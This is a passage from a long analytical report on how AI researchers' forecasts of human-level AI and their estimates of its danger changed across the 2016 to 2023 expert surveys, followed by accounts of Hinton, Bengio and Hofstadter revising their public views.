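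The event had become easier, though, because the new definition required just over 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task. If respondents took the definition seriously, an unchanged date for an easier event means they had become slightly more pessimistic about progress. But they may have paid the definition little attention. A poll that Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, ran in early 2017 suggests this, because it used the still easier definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey, most human professions, and produced nearly the same date as the other two definitions. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives the median 50% date as 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts.

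### The 49 people who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, and kept the original definition of HLMI for them. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of these could be matched to usable forecasts from both years. In their combined forecast, the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. The three years that had passed without HLMI do not explain this shift, because the group's combined 2016 forecast gave it only a 0.6% chance of arriving before 2025.

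Zhang and colleagues tested whether the shift could be due to chance by shuffling the labels "2016" and "2019" and counting how often the shuffled data produced a gap as large as the real one. This happened in about one shuffle in ten, so the shift was not significant at the usual 5% level. The paper's supplement separates the results by the two wordings of the question. The organisers had assigned each person a wording at random in 2016 and used the same one for that person in 2019.

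| Group and question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 people: years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| 27 people: years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| 27 people: years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| 22 people: chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| 22 people: chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| 22 people: chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Among the 27 who named years, the median 50% date moved slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059, and a test of all their answers found no sign of a change (p = 0.86). The whole move towards later dates came from the 22 who gave probabilities. A 40-year period starting in 2019 ends three years later than one starting in 2016, so someone whose beliefs hadn't changed should have given a slightly higher probability the second time. Instead, their median probability fell by more than half. On its own, this change is significant at the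 5% level (p = 0.0257), but the standard correction for running two tests lowers the threshold to 0.025, and the p-value is just above that.

The two groups' forecasts shifted in the same direction only for the early years. In the first group, the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2033 to 2039. In the second, the estimated chance of HLMI within ten years fell. Neither result suggests that people who had watched three more years of progress came to think HLMI was closer.

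A panel of 49 people can reliably detect a shift in either direction only if it is fairly one-sided. Suppose that 60% of all the 2016 respondents had moved their dates later and 40% had moved them earlier. In a simple test that counts how many people moved each way, at least 32 of the 49 must have moved in the same direction for the result to be significant, and a random sample would reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time. The panel would probably have shown a change if nearly everyone had shortened their timelines, but it was far too small to compare people who had changed jobs with people who had not.

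Individual answers changed even though the median held steady. Among the 27 people who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125. That is an average drop of 328 years, so at least one person must have cut their answer by more than 300 years.

The panel was also selective, because its members had chosen to reply twice. They made up 3% of the authors first invited in 2016. Of those who replied the second time, 14% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. The panel therefore provides the least evidence about researchers with first degrees from Asia, who had given the earliest dates.

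### Forecasts for particular tasks

Both surveys also included forecasts for narrower tasks, averaging about 36 answers per task. Zhang and colleagues report much larger changes in these forecasts. The 50% date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. They suggest this may reflect advances in transformers (the type of neural network behind modern language models), such as Google's BERT in 2018. For 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys, the new respondents gave an earlier date than those in 2016.

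That count comes from median parameters and depends heavily on how the answers are combined. When Zhang and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities instead, only 7 of the 18 tasks moved earlier. The selected tasks below show the difference.

| Task | Change in 50% date, median parameters | Change in 50% date, mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | 29 years earlier | 19 years earlier |
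| Write a bestselling novel | 25 years earlier | 15 years earlier |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 12 years earlier | 18 years earlier |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 9 years earlier | 2 years earlier |
| Write simple Python programs | 3 years earlier | 3 years later |
| Write a good history essay | 2 years later | Under 1 year later |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 1 year later | 1 year later |
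| Fold laundry | 2 years later | 4 years later |

The predicted dates for the novel, the theorems and the Putnam, which respondents in 2016 had placed furthest in the future, changed a lot under both methods. Language models don't fully explain this, because the largest change was in mathematics, while the dates for translation and essays, which depend directly on language, barely moved. Changes in wording explain some of the delays. In 2016 a task counted once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, but in 2019 someone had to have achieved it and made it public. The essay task also changed from a high-school essay to a ten-page essay for a college class.

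Another change in wording could have made the forecasts earlier. Half the respondents estimated how likely each task was to be achieved within set periods, which were 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. The shorter periods may have led them to think the tasks were close. The other respondents named the number of years until each task reached three set probabilities, which were the same in both surveys. Their median estimate for a bestselling novel fell from 30 years to 15, which moves the date from 2046 to 2034, about half the published change. The shift was therefore probably real, but smaller than published. This comparison is based on 27 answers in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

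The panel provides no evidence that individuals changed their minds about these tasks. Only one member forecast the novel in both years, and that person's 50% point moved from 50 years away to 70. Across all tasks, the panel's 2016 and 2019 forecasts did not differ significantly. Members who named years gave somewhat longer waits the second time, perhaps because the wording was stricter. The sharp changes are between different samples of conference authors, and some could be due to differences in who was in each sample.

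### Why the HLMI date could stay the same

Researchers can consistently expect a novel much sooner without expecting HLMI any sooner. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only with the last one:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ), where each T is the date at which machines can do one task.

If a researcher expects AI to be able to do the hardest task in 2060, changing their forecast for writing a novel from 2059 to 2034 leaves their HLMI forecast at 2060. On this reading, a language model that writes well is some evidence about writing but very little about the last remaining task, which might be surgery or research.

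The answers suggest that researchers did not reason this way, however. Zhang and colleagues compared 782 task forecasts with the HLMI dates given by the 266 people who made them and found no significant relation. By their estimate, someone who expected HLMI to take twice as long expected a given task to take only about 5% longer, though the data are compatible with anything up to roughly 30%. The link would probably be stronger if both answers reflected general views about the speed of progress. In 2016, a third of respondents said that they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive. Many probably answered from a loose impression that it would arrive around the middle of the century, which new results on particular tasks had not yet changed.

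Researchers may have revised their views of tasks on which they had seen progress, but the surveys provide limited evidence of this because nobody recorded which systems each respondent had used or read about. Expectations about Atari games lagged well behind progress. The 50% date was 2033 in the 2016 survey and 2024 in the 2019 survey, but in March 2020 DeepMind published a system that met the human benchmark.

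### Estimates of danger

In 2019, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, down from 5% in 2016. The median stayed at 20% for "extremely good" and 10% for "on balance bad", rose from 25% to 27% for "on balance good", and fell from 20% to 16% for neutral. The 2019 mean for an extremely bad outcome was higher than the median, at 7%, because a minority gave it a much higher probability. In the same survey, 11% of respondents were certain that the outcome would be good.

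The fall from 5% to 2% is weak evidence that opinion changed. When most people choose small round numbers, a few different respondents can move the median from one to another, and the median was back at 5% in 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues converted each person's five probabilities into a score from −2 (certainly extremely bad) to +2 (certainly extremely good). The average score rose from 0.52 to 0.59 (p = 0.08). They did not test the fall in the median separately.

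Sixty-eight people answered this question in both years, more than the number who gave timelines in both. Their average score fell by 0.006, with a margin of error of about ±0.18, so a large general swing towards optimism or alarm is unlikely. But people can change their estimates of extreme outcomes without changing their score. For example, someone could lower their probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from 10% to 5% and keep the same score if they also lowered "extremely good" by five percentage points and moved all ten points to neutral.

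### Question wording and personal traits

Zhang and colleagues used a regression to test what predicted the new respondents' 50% dates. Question wording had the clearest effect, with people asked to name years expecting a wait about 43% shorter than people asked for probabilities. Those with a first degree from Asia expected a wait about 39% shorter than those with one from North America. The paper's text gives 57% and 49%, but those figures come from reading log-scale coefficients directly as percentages. Gender, time since the first degree, citations and familiarity with AI safety made no detectable difference. None of the results, including the one for wording, remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of predictors tested.

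In the 2016 regression the order was reversed. Region was the strongest predictor, and naming years in the question shortened the predicted wait by about 29%. The organisers assigned the wording at random, so its effect cannot come from differences between the people in each group, but the effects of region and other traits could.

Place of work is the only predictor in the 2019 regression related to employer incentives. University researchers expected to wait about 19% longer than others, with a 95% interval from 16% shorter to 69% longer. This interval is too wide to establish a difference between universities and companies or to rule out a substantial one.

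## 2022 to 2023: the survey forecast for human-level AI moves thirteen years closer

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey twice, once before and once after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In June and July 2022, it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another survey was using the other half, and 738 replied (17%). In October 2023, it wrote to researchers who had published at six venues and offered each $50. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 replied (15%). The two surveys asked nearly identical questions, and each respondent received a random selection of them.

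### How far the dates moved

Grace and colleagues give the combined forecasts from all three surveys.

| Event | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but more than half of that reversed a shift to later dates between 2016 and 2022, and the 2022 figure came from only 202 answers. The 10% dates, however, were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016.

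The forecast dates moved 13 years closer for HLMI and 48 years closer for FAOL, but the expected waits shortened by almost the same proportion, slightly more than a third. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. Respondents may have formed a general impression that AI was progressing faster and applied it to whichever question they received.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether chance could explain the shift. The test drops the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest. They ran it only on the respondents who named years. The table shows the results for the two main questions and some others.

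| Event | Reduction in average wait, 2022 to 2023 (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |
| Job of an AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Job of a surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
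| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Job of a truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |

The changes for HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052) are very unlikely to be due to chance. About 1.2 years of each reduction is the time that passed between the surveys, which makes little difference to either result.

Allowing for the time between the surveys makes a large difference to the results for narrower tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved to an earlier date and 11 to a later one, with an average move of one year earlier. Seven of the 32 waits shortened by a statistically significant amount. But each wait would have shortened by 1.2 years even if the predicted dates had stayed the same, and writing a bestselling novel is the only task for which the whole interval for the shortening is above 1.2 years. Fourteen months of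 rapid progress therefore clearly changed the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, but had little visible effect on most of the forecasts for particular tasks.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the surveys and found that 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The forecast dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, but the date for AI researchers did not. The expected waits may still have shortened, because the later surveys came six or seven years after the 2016 one.

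### Whether different people answered

The most obvious explanation for the shift is that ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both came out between the two surveys, changed researchers' minds. A difference in who answered each survey could also have produced it.

The four venues added to the 2023 survey do not explain the change in forecasts. In 2023, 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their 50% date for HLMI was within three months of the other participants' date. For FAOL, the two groups differed by about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year shift between surveys.

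The mix of countries can't explain the shift either. Respondents with a first degree from Asia made up 39% of those who forecast HLMI and gave their region, and they expected it 11 years sooner than the others. Even if the 2022 sample had contained none of them and the 2023 sample had contained nobody else, the 50% date would have moved by about 11 years, less than the actual 13. Citations and time in the field had no significant effect on the forecasts.

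Question wording did not produce the shift either. The 2023 respondents who gave probabilities implied later dates, but even they put a 50% chance of human-level AI 34 years away, closer than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

A change in who was willing to reply is harder to rule out. After a year of headlines about AI, people impressed by the new models may have been keener to take a survey on "the future of AI progress", as the invitation called it. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain it would come by 2047, leaving them out would push the combined date back by only three or four years. A milder bias among the other 92% would not show up in these figures, but it would have to be widespread to account for the thirteen-year shift.

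The surveys did not follow a fixed group of researchers over time. Some researchers probably answered both, but Grace and colleagues did not compare their answers, so the forecast could have moved closer because everyone shortened their estimates modestly or because a minority shortened theirs drastically.

### New models or public letters

Forecasts moved furthest for language tasks, as expected if language models caused the shift. Eleven of the 32 shared tasks involve written or spoken language, such as translation, transcription, answering questions and writing fiction. Among respondents who named years, the waits for these tasks fell by 2.7 years on average. The waits for the ten tasks involving games or robots fell by 1.0 year, no more than the time between the surveys. The pattern is not perfect, since the forecast for the running robot also moved, and the estimates for single tasks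 are noisy. But a general rise in enthusiasm for technology would not obviously shorten the waits for language tasks more than those for games and robots.

The forecast probably moved because of something most respondents saw outside their own research. Another question in all three surveys was whether progress in the respondent's own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time there. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Researchers' views of their own areas hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, while the field's forecast for HLMI came a third closer.

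OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model that could already write fluent prose, in 2020, yet the forecast HLMI date in summer 2022 was almost the same as in 2016. If published results were enough to change forecasts, some of the change should have appeared by then. Far more people tried ChatGPT than had ever used GPT-3, which is consistent with direct exposure changing the forecasts. But ChatGPT was also widely discussed, so the publicity could also explain the change.

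The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues lists two public letters among the events of 2023, alongside ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard, Bing and Claude. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause in training the largest models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a short statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent researchers signed both letters, so social influence was clearly acting on researchers' beliefs at the same time as the new models.

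The letters warned of danger, but researchers' estimates of danger did not rise, which suggests that the letters did not persuade many of them. Most respondents did not favor slowing down either. Asked in October 2023 which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The 2022 survey did not include this question, so support for slowing down may have risen from a lower level. The letters might also have shortened timelines without raising concern, because readers learn from a call to pause that well-known people think powerful AI is close.

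Researchers may have begun to talk about timelines more, though the evidence is slight. In 2023, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, down from more than half in 2016. People usually discover disagreements by discussing them, but they could also learn of them from the news.

Employer incentives are a less likely cause of such a fast change, because few people can have changed employers in fourteen months and industry staff were under-represented among the respondents. Commercial excitement could still have affected people who stayed in their jobs, and the survey cannot separate the effect of that excitement from the effect of the models that caused it.

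The evidence therefore supports a real drop, of roughly a third, in how long conference authors expected to wait for human-level AI. Language models probably prompted the shift, and the two letters probably contributed less. The survey cannot show whether people changed their forecasts because they had used the models or because of what others said about them, since it included no questions on either. One extra question, about how much respondents used the models, would have been enough to compare the forecasts of heavy users and non-users. If those forecasts had been the same in 2023, what others said would be the more likely explanation.

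### What respondents said about danger

Every respondent in 2023 received the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and nearly all received one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Outcome, 2023 survey | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
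|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

As in 2019, a minority gave an extremely bad outcome a very high probability. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

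These probabilities are rough. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one form of it. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the most likely reason is that the narrower question described how extinction could happen, which made it easier to imagine.

The medians were the same as in 2022, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least a 10% chance had fallen from 48% to 38%. The drop in the mean was reassuring, and proportionally about as large as the drop in the expected wait for HLMI.

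Part of that fall may come from who finished the survey. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about long-run effects. In 2023, 95% finished and 2,704 of 2,778 answered it. If unconcerned people were more likely to give up in 2022, the mean for that year was too high. If all 179 people who didn't answer would have said 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%. Dropouts could therefore account for much of the fall to 9%, but not all of it. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions between the surveys.

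### Why the dates moved and the median estimate of danger did not

One reason is that the question about long-run effects assumes that HLMI will arrive. Someone who now expects it 13 years sooner need not change their answer unless they think an earlier arrival is more dangerous.

The overall risk also depends on whether HLMI arrives, and whether it rose or fell between the two surveys depends on whether we use the median or the mean. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey and roughly 60% in the 2023 survey. Multiplying these by the median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome gives the chance that HLMI arrives by 2060 and eventually turns out extremely badly, which rises from 2.5% to 3%. With the means, it falls from 7% to 5.4%. This calculation ignores any link between a person's timeline and their view of the danger.

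Respondents also kept the same views about what would follow HLMI. In both surveys the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Extreme outcomes are more plausible if this happens soon after HLMI. ChatGPT gave evidence about how quickly AI was improving, but much less about what would happen after HLMI.

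The median also does not reflect changes among the higher answers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. The median could not drop below 5% until that share fell under half, so it did not change even though the number of respondents giving 10% or more fell sharply.

Other measures show that concern had already risen before ChatGPT. The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023. The share who thought the problem that Stuart Russell describes was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI fell from 63% in 2016 to 30% in 2023.

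Attitudes to danger thus changed mostly before 2022, while the forecast date for HLMI was stable, and barely changed between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved. A single cause acting on both would have changed them at the same time. The surveys do not show what raised concern before 2022, but it cannot have been a belief across the field that HLMI was nearer.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics have often pointed to the survey's 15% response rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, the organisers reply that this is normal or better for a survey of its size. They cite Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but would predict about 10% for a survey with over 20,000 invitations. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited in a similar way, had a 4% response rate.

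Even with a normal response rate, the results could be biased if people who worry about AI were more likely to respond. The difference would not have to be large to matter. 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If they had been more than 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would be below 5%. If people who gave at least 10% had been twice as likely to respond as others, their true share would be about 23% instead of 38%.

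AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers concerned about AI were more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI.

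That last reply is good evidence for the median, and the figures that seem to weaken it for the rest of the distribution probably contain an error. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought more about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But they also report a median of 5% for the first group, which is impossible if 71% of it answered above 10%. Their table probably has two numbers swapped. Switching them back makes the share 41%, which also fits the 38% for all respondents. Thinking about the subject would then make only a modest difference to the answers, and over-representing people who think about it would bias the results only to a limited extent.

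People working in Asia were less likely to reply, and respondents educated there expected HLMI sooner and gave extinction a higher probability. A fully representative sample might therefore have given earlier dates and a higher probability of extinction. But Sarma and colleagues suggest that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the forecast dates too early.

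Some critics consider the questions leading. The organisers reply that half the respondents saw everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before anything about extinction. That order makes people less likely to quit in annoyance, but it does not show whether naming extinction as an example raises the probability they give. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave extinction from AI a probability almost a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as the chance of death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair point about tiny probabilities, but a respondent with no firm view might still type 5% under one wording and 1% under another.

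AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear what respondents picture when they choose "extremely bad". Some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and AI Impacts warns that "risk of extinction" may be a misleading summary. It also accepts that answers depend too much on wording to be reliable forecasts.

Leading questions would distort the measured level of concern more than the change in it. The main questions were worded the same way in 2022 and 2023, so any bias from the wording should have affected both surveys similarly. The same applies to the suspicion that AI Impacts slanted the survey to please funders who worry about AI. The organisers reply that such funding has been easy to find, and that much of it went on payments to respondents, in order to reduce bias.

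The unexplained gap between HLMI and FAOL is a more serious reason to doubt the dates. It was more than sixty years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues suggest that the FAOL question may lead to later dates because respondents first consider four particular jobs and then name one they expect to be among the last automated. Also, only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of that size.

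Most readers have heard only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted either forecast. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski therefore recommends using the pooled forecast as the headline and reporting its range as well as its 50% date. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

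The reanalysis also shows that respondents disagreed widely about dates. For 2048, a quarter of their curves were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%. Answers about FAOL by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so few people held a view close to the average. Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 answers, so there is no equivalent 2022 date to compare with 2073, and the reanalysis neither confirms nor contradicts the thirteen-year move.

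### The survey of 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results after October 2025 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Impacts lists no later survey, so by December 2026 the newest answers in the longest-running series on the subject were about two years old.

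## 2022 to 2025: prominent researchers who changed their public position, and some who did not

The surveys show that forecasts changed, but contain almost nothing about why individual respondents changed theirs. Several well-known researchers have explained in essays and long interviews why they changed their minds, but these accounts cover only a handful of people.

### How to treat a public reversal as evidence

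A useful record for each person includes a dated statement from before the change and one from after it, the event the person credits, their employer at both times, and what they gained or lost by taking the new position. The earlier statement matters most, because someone who now expects human-level AI soon may exaggerate how distant it used to seem, and only a record made at the time can correct this. Employers, gains and losses help show whether self-interest could explain the change, since it is a poor explanation for a statement that hurts the speaker.

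Even honest people may be wrong about their own reasons. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the journalist Joshua Rothman in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that when writers explain afterwards how they chose their next word, the story they make up has "some element of truth but definitely not the whole story". Researchers' explanations of why they changed their forecasts are probably incomplete in the same way.

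Journalists also prefer to write about famous people who have changed sides. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 senior researchers become alarmed, and the press reports on half of them but on only 5% of the other 900. Readers would hear from 50 people who changed their minds and 45 who did not, and might think that half the field had changed when only a tenth had. Public reversals can therefore show why experts change their minds, but not how often they do.

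The table covers five people. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines. Ajeya Cotra forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position | Employer, before and after |
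|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2015: AI "no sooner than 2070" | May 2023: no longer thinks it is 30 to 50 years away | Google, which he left that month |
| Bengio | Recalled in 2023: "decades to centuries" | 2023: 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | University of Montreal throughout |
| Hofstadter | Recalled in 2023: hundreds of years | June 2023: perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 | Indiana University throughout |
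| Cotra | 2020: even chance of transformative AI by about 2050 | 2022: even chance by about 2040 | Open Philanthropy throughout |
| LeCun | May 2023: rejects the idea that machines will dominate people | October 2026: "zero concerns" about extinction | Meta, then his own company |

### Geoffrey Hinton

At a 2015 conference in London, Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070. A reporter standing nearby heard the remark, which appears in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In May 2023 he recalled having thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", in a *New York Times* interview quoted in Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. Counting from 2023, that gives 2053 to 2073 or later, which is consistent with his 2015 forecast.

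Hinton seems to have thought all along that AI would be dangerous if it came, and to have changed his mind mainly about when it would come. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, and he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he carried on with the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date of HLMI likewise moved much closer while the median estimate of danger stayed the same.

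Hinton explained his reasons at length in May 2024, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). In early 2023 he was looking for a way to run language models on analog hardware that would use 30 watts instead of megawatts. He had assumed for fifty years that making computers more like the brain would make them better, but the project convinced him that digital computers have an advantage brains can never have.

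Digital models have the advantage that they can share what they learn. Engineers can run many identical copies of a network and give each copy a different part of the data. Each copy works out how its weights should change to reduce its errors, the copies pool these changes, and all of them apply the result. Each copy therefore benefits from data it never saw. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to explain things in sentences. Hinton said that copies of a model share trillions of bits. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, a figure Bengio cites, so a person would need about 800 years to speak one trillion bits.

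This is an argument rather than a test result, and Hinton had not learned a new fact about computers, since engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for years. The performance of recent models seems to have made that fact matter to him, because he used it to explain why GPT-4 knows so much more than any person. He had also told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that a Google language model called PaLM had shocked him by explaining a joke. Both accounts can be true, but together they make it hard to attribute his change of mind to a single event.

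Hinton changed his mind while he still worked at Google, so his salary did not stop him from reaching a view that was awkward for the company. It did affect what he felt able to say publicly. He wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business and said that "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that", according to *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review*. He also wrote that Google "has acted very responsibly", as Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports. For a few months, his private belief and his public position differed because of his employer, and anonymous surveys might detect gaps of this kind.

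Hinton has said that colleagues also influenced him after he had become worried. Around March 2023 he began talking to people who already feared an existential threat, and they encouraged him to go public. He had less to lose by speaking out than most employees would have, because he was 75, had intended to retire at about that age anyway, and had sold a company to Google for $44 million ten years earlier.

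Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he predicted that within five years AI would be much better than doctors at reading medical images. In 2024 he said the prediction had been wrong and that AI would need another five to ten years. He had been too optimistic about this task while thinking human-level AI was more than fifty years away. Respondents to the 2019 survey also gave forecasts for single tasks that were only weakly related to their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive.

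### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio gives the fullest first-person account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it partly to correct the BBC, which reported in a May 2023 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said this, which is a reason to prefer essays and transcripts to news summaries.

Bengio had read Stuart Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals years earlier, in a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He followed the reasoning but continued his work as before. Human-level AI seemed so far off, and the systems in his laboratory so incompetent, that he found it hard to feel threatened.

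When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. He had long argued that neural networks lacked "system 2" abilities, meaning slow and deliberate reasoning, and had written papers on what was missing. GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and better or more data. He had also spent over two years on a training method that might close the rest of the gap in reasoning. Far fewer obstacles to human-level AI therefore remained than he had supposed.

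His account is good evidence that using the models can change a forecast. He had known the argument for years, but his timeline changed only after he had used them. Using them may not have been enough by itself, however. His own unfinished research was part of the reason, and few other ChatGPT users had similar research.

Bengio also describes the change as unpleasant, so wishful thinking is an unlikely source of his new view. Accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his career, and he thinks people in that position tend to dismiss such thoughts or take comfort in reassuring arguments. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Even afterwards, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

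Psychological resistance might explain why other researchers did not change their minds, but this explanation deserves little weight because a critic can apply it to any disagreement. Someone known for warnings would also find it painful to withdraw them, and Bengio acknowledges that biases probably still affect his own thinking.

### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter had more of his own work at stake than the other two. His books argue that a self arises from a system that represents itself, in what he calls a strange loop. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 conversation with Kim about the new models, he recalled thinking that machines would take hundreds of years to come near the human mind, and that even then they would remain below it. Part of him now expected them to surpass people in five years, part of him in twenty, and part of him had no idea.

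The structure of language models surprised Hofstadter as much as their ability. When such a model produces a word, signals pass through its layers in one direction only, and he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network without internal loops. (The model does read each word it has written before producing the next, which is a kind of loop.) He also mentioned seeing ChatGPT offer a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. He was frightened anyway, because such nonsense was becoming rarer.

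Hofstadter's views had been changing for more than twenty years before the interview, though to someone who had read only his articles it would have looked like a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4. He had attacked GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public, but according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* he had been voicing similar fears in private since at least 2014. In May of that year he told a group of about twenty Google engineers that he was "terrified". His doubts went back to chess. In 1979 he had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion without being able to do anything else.

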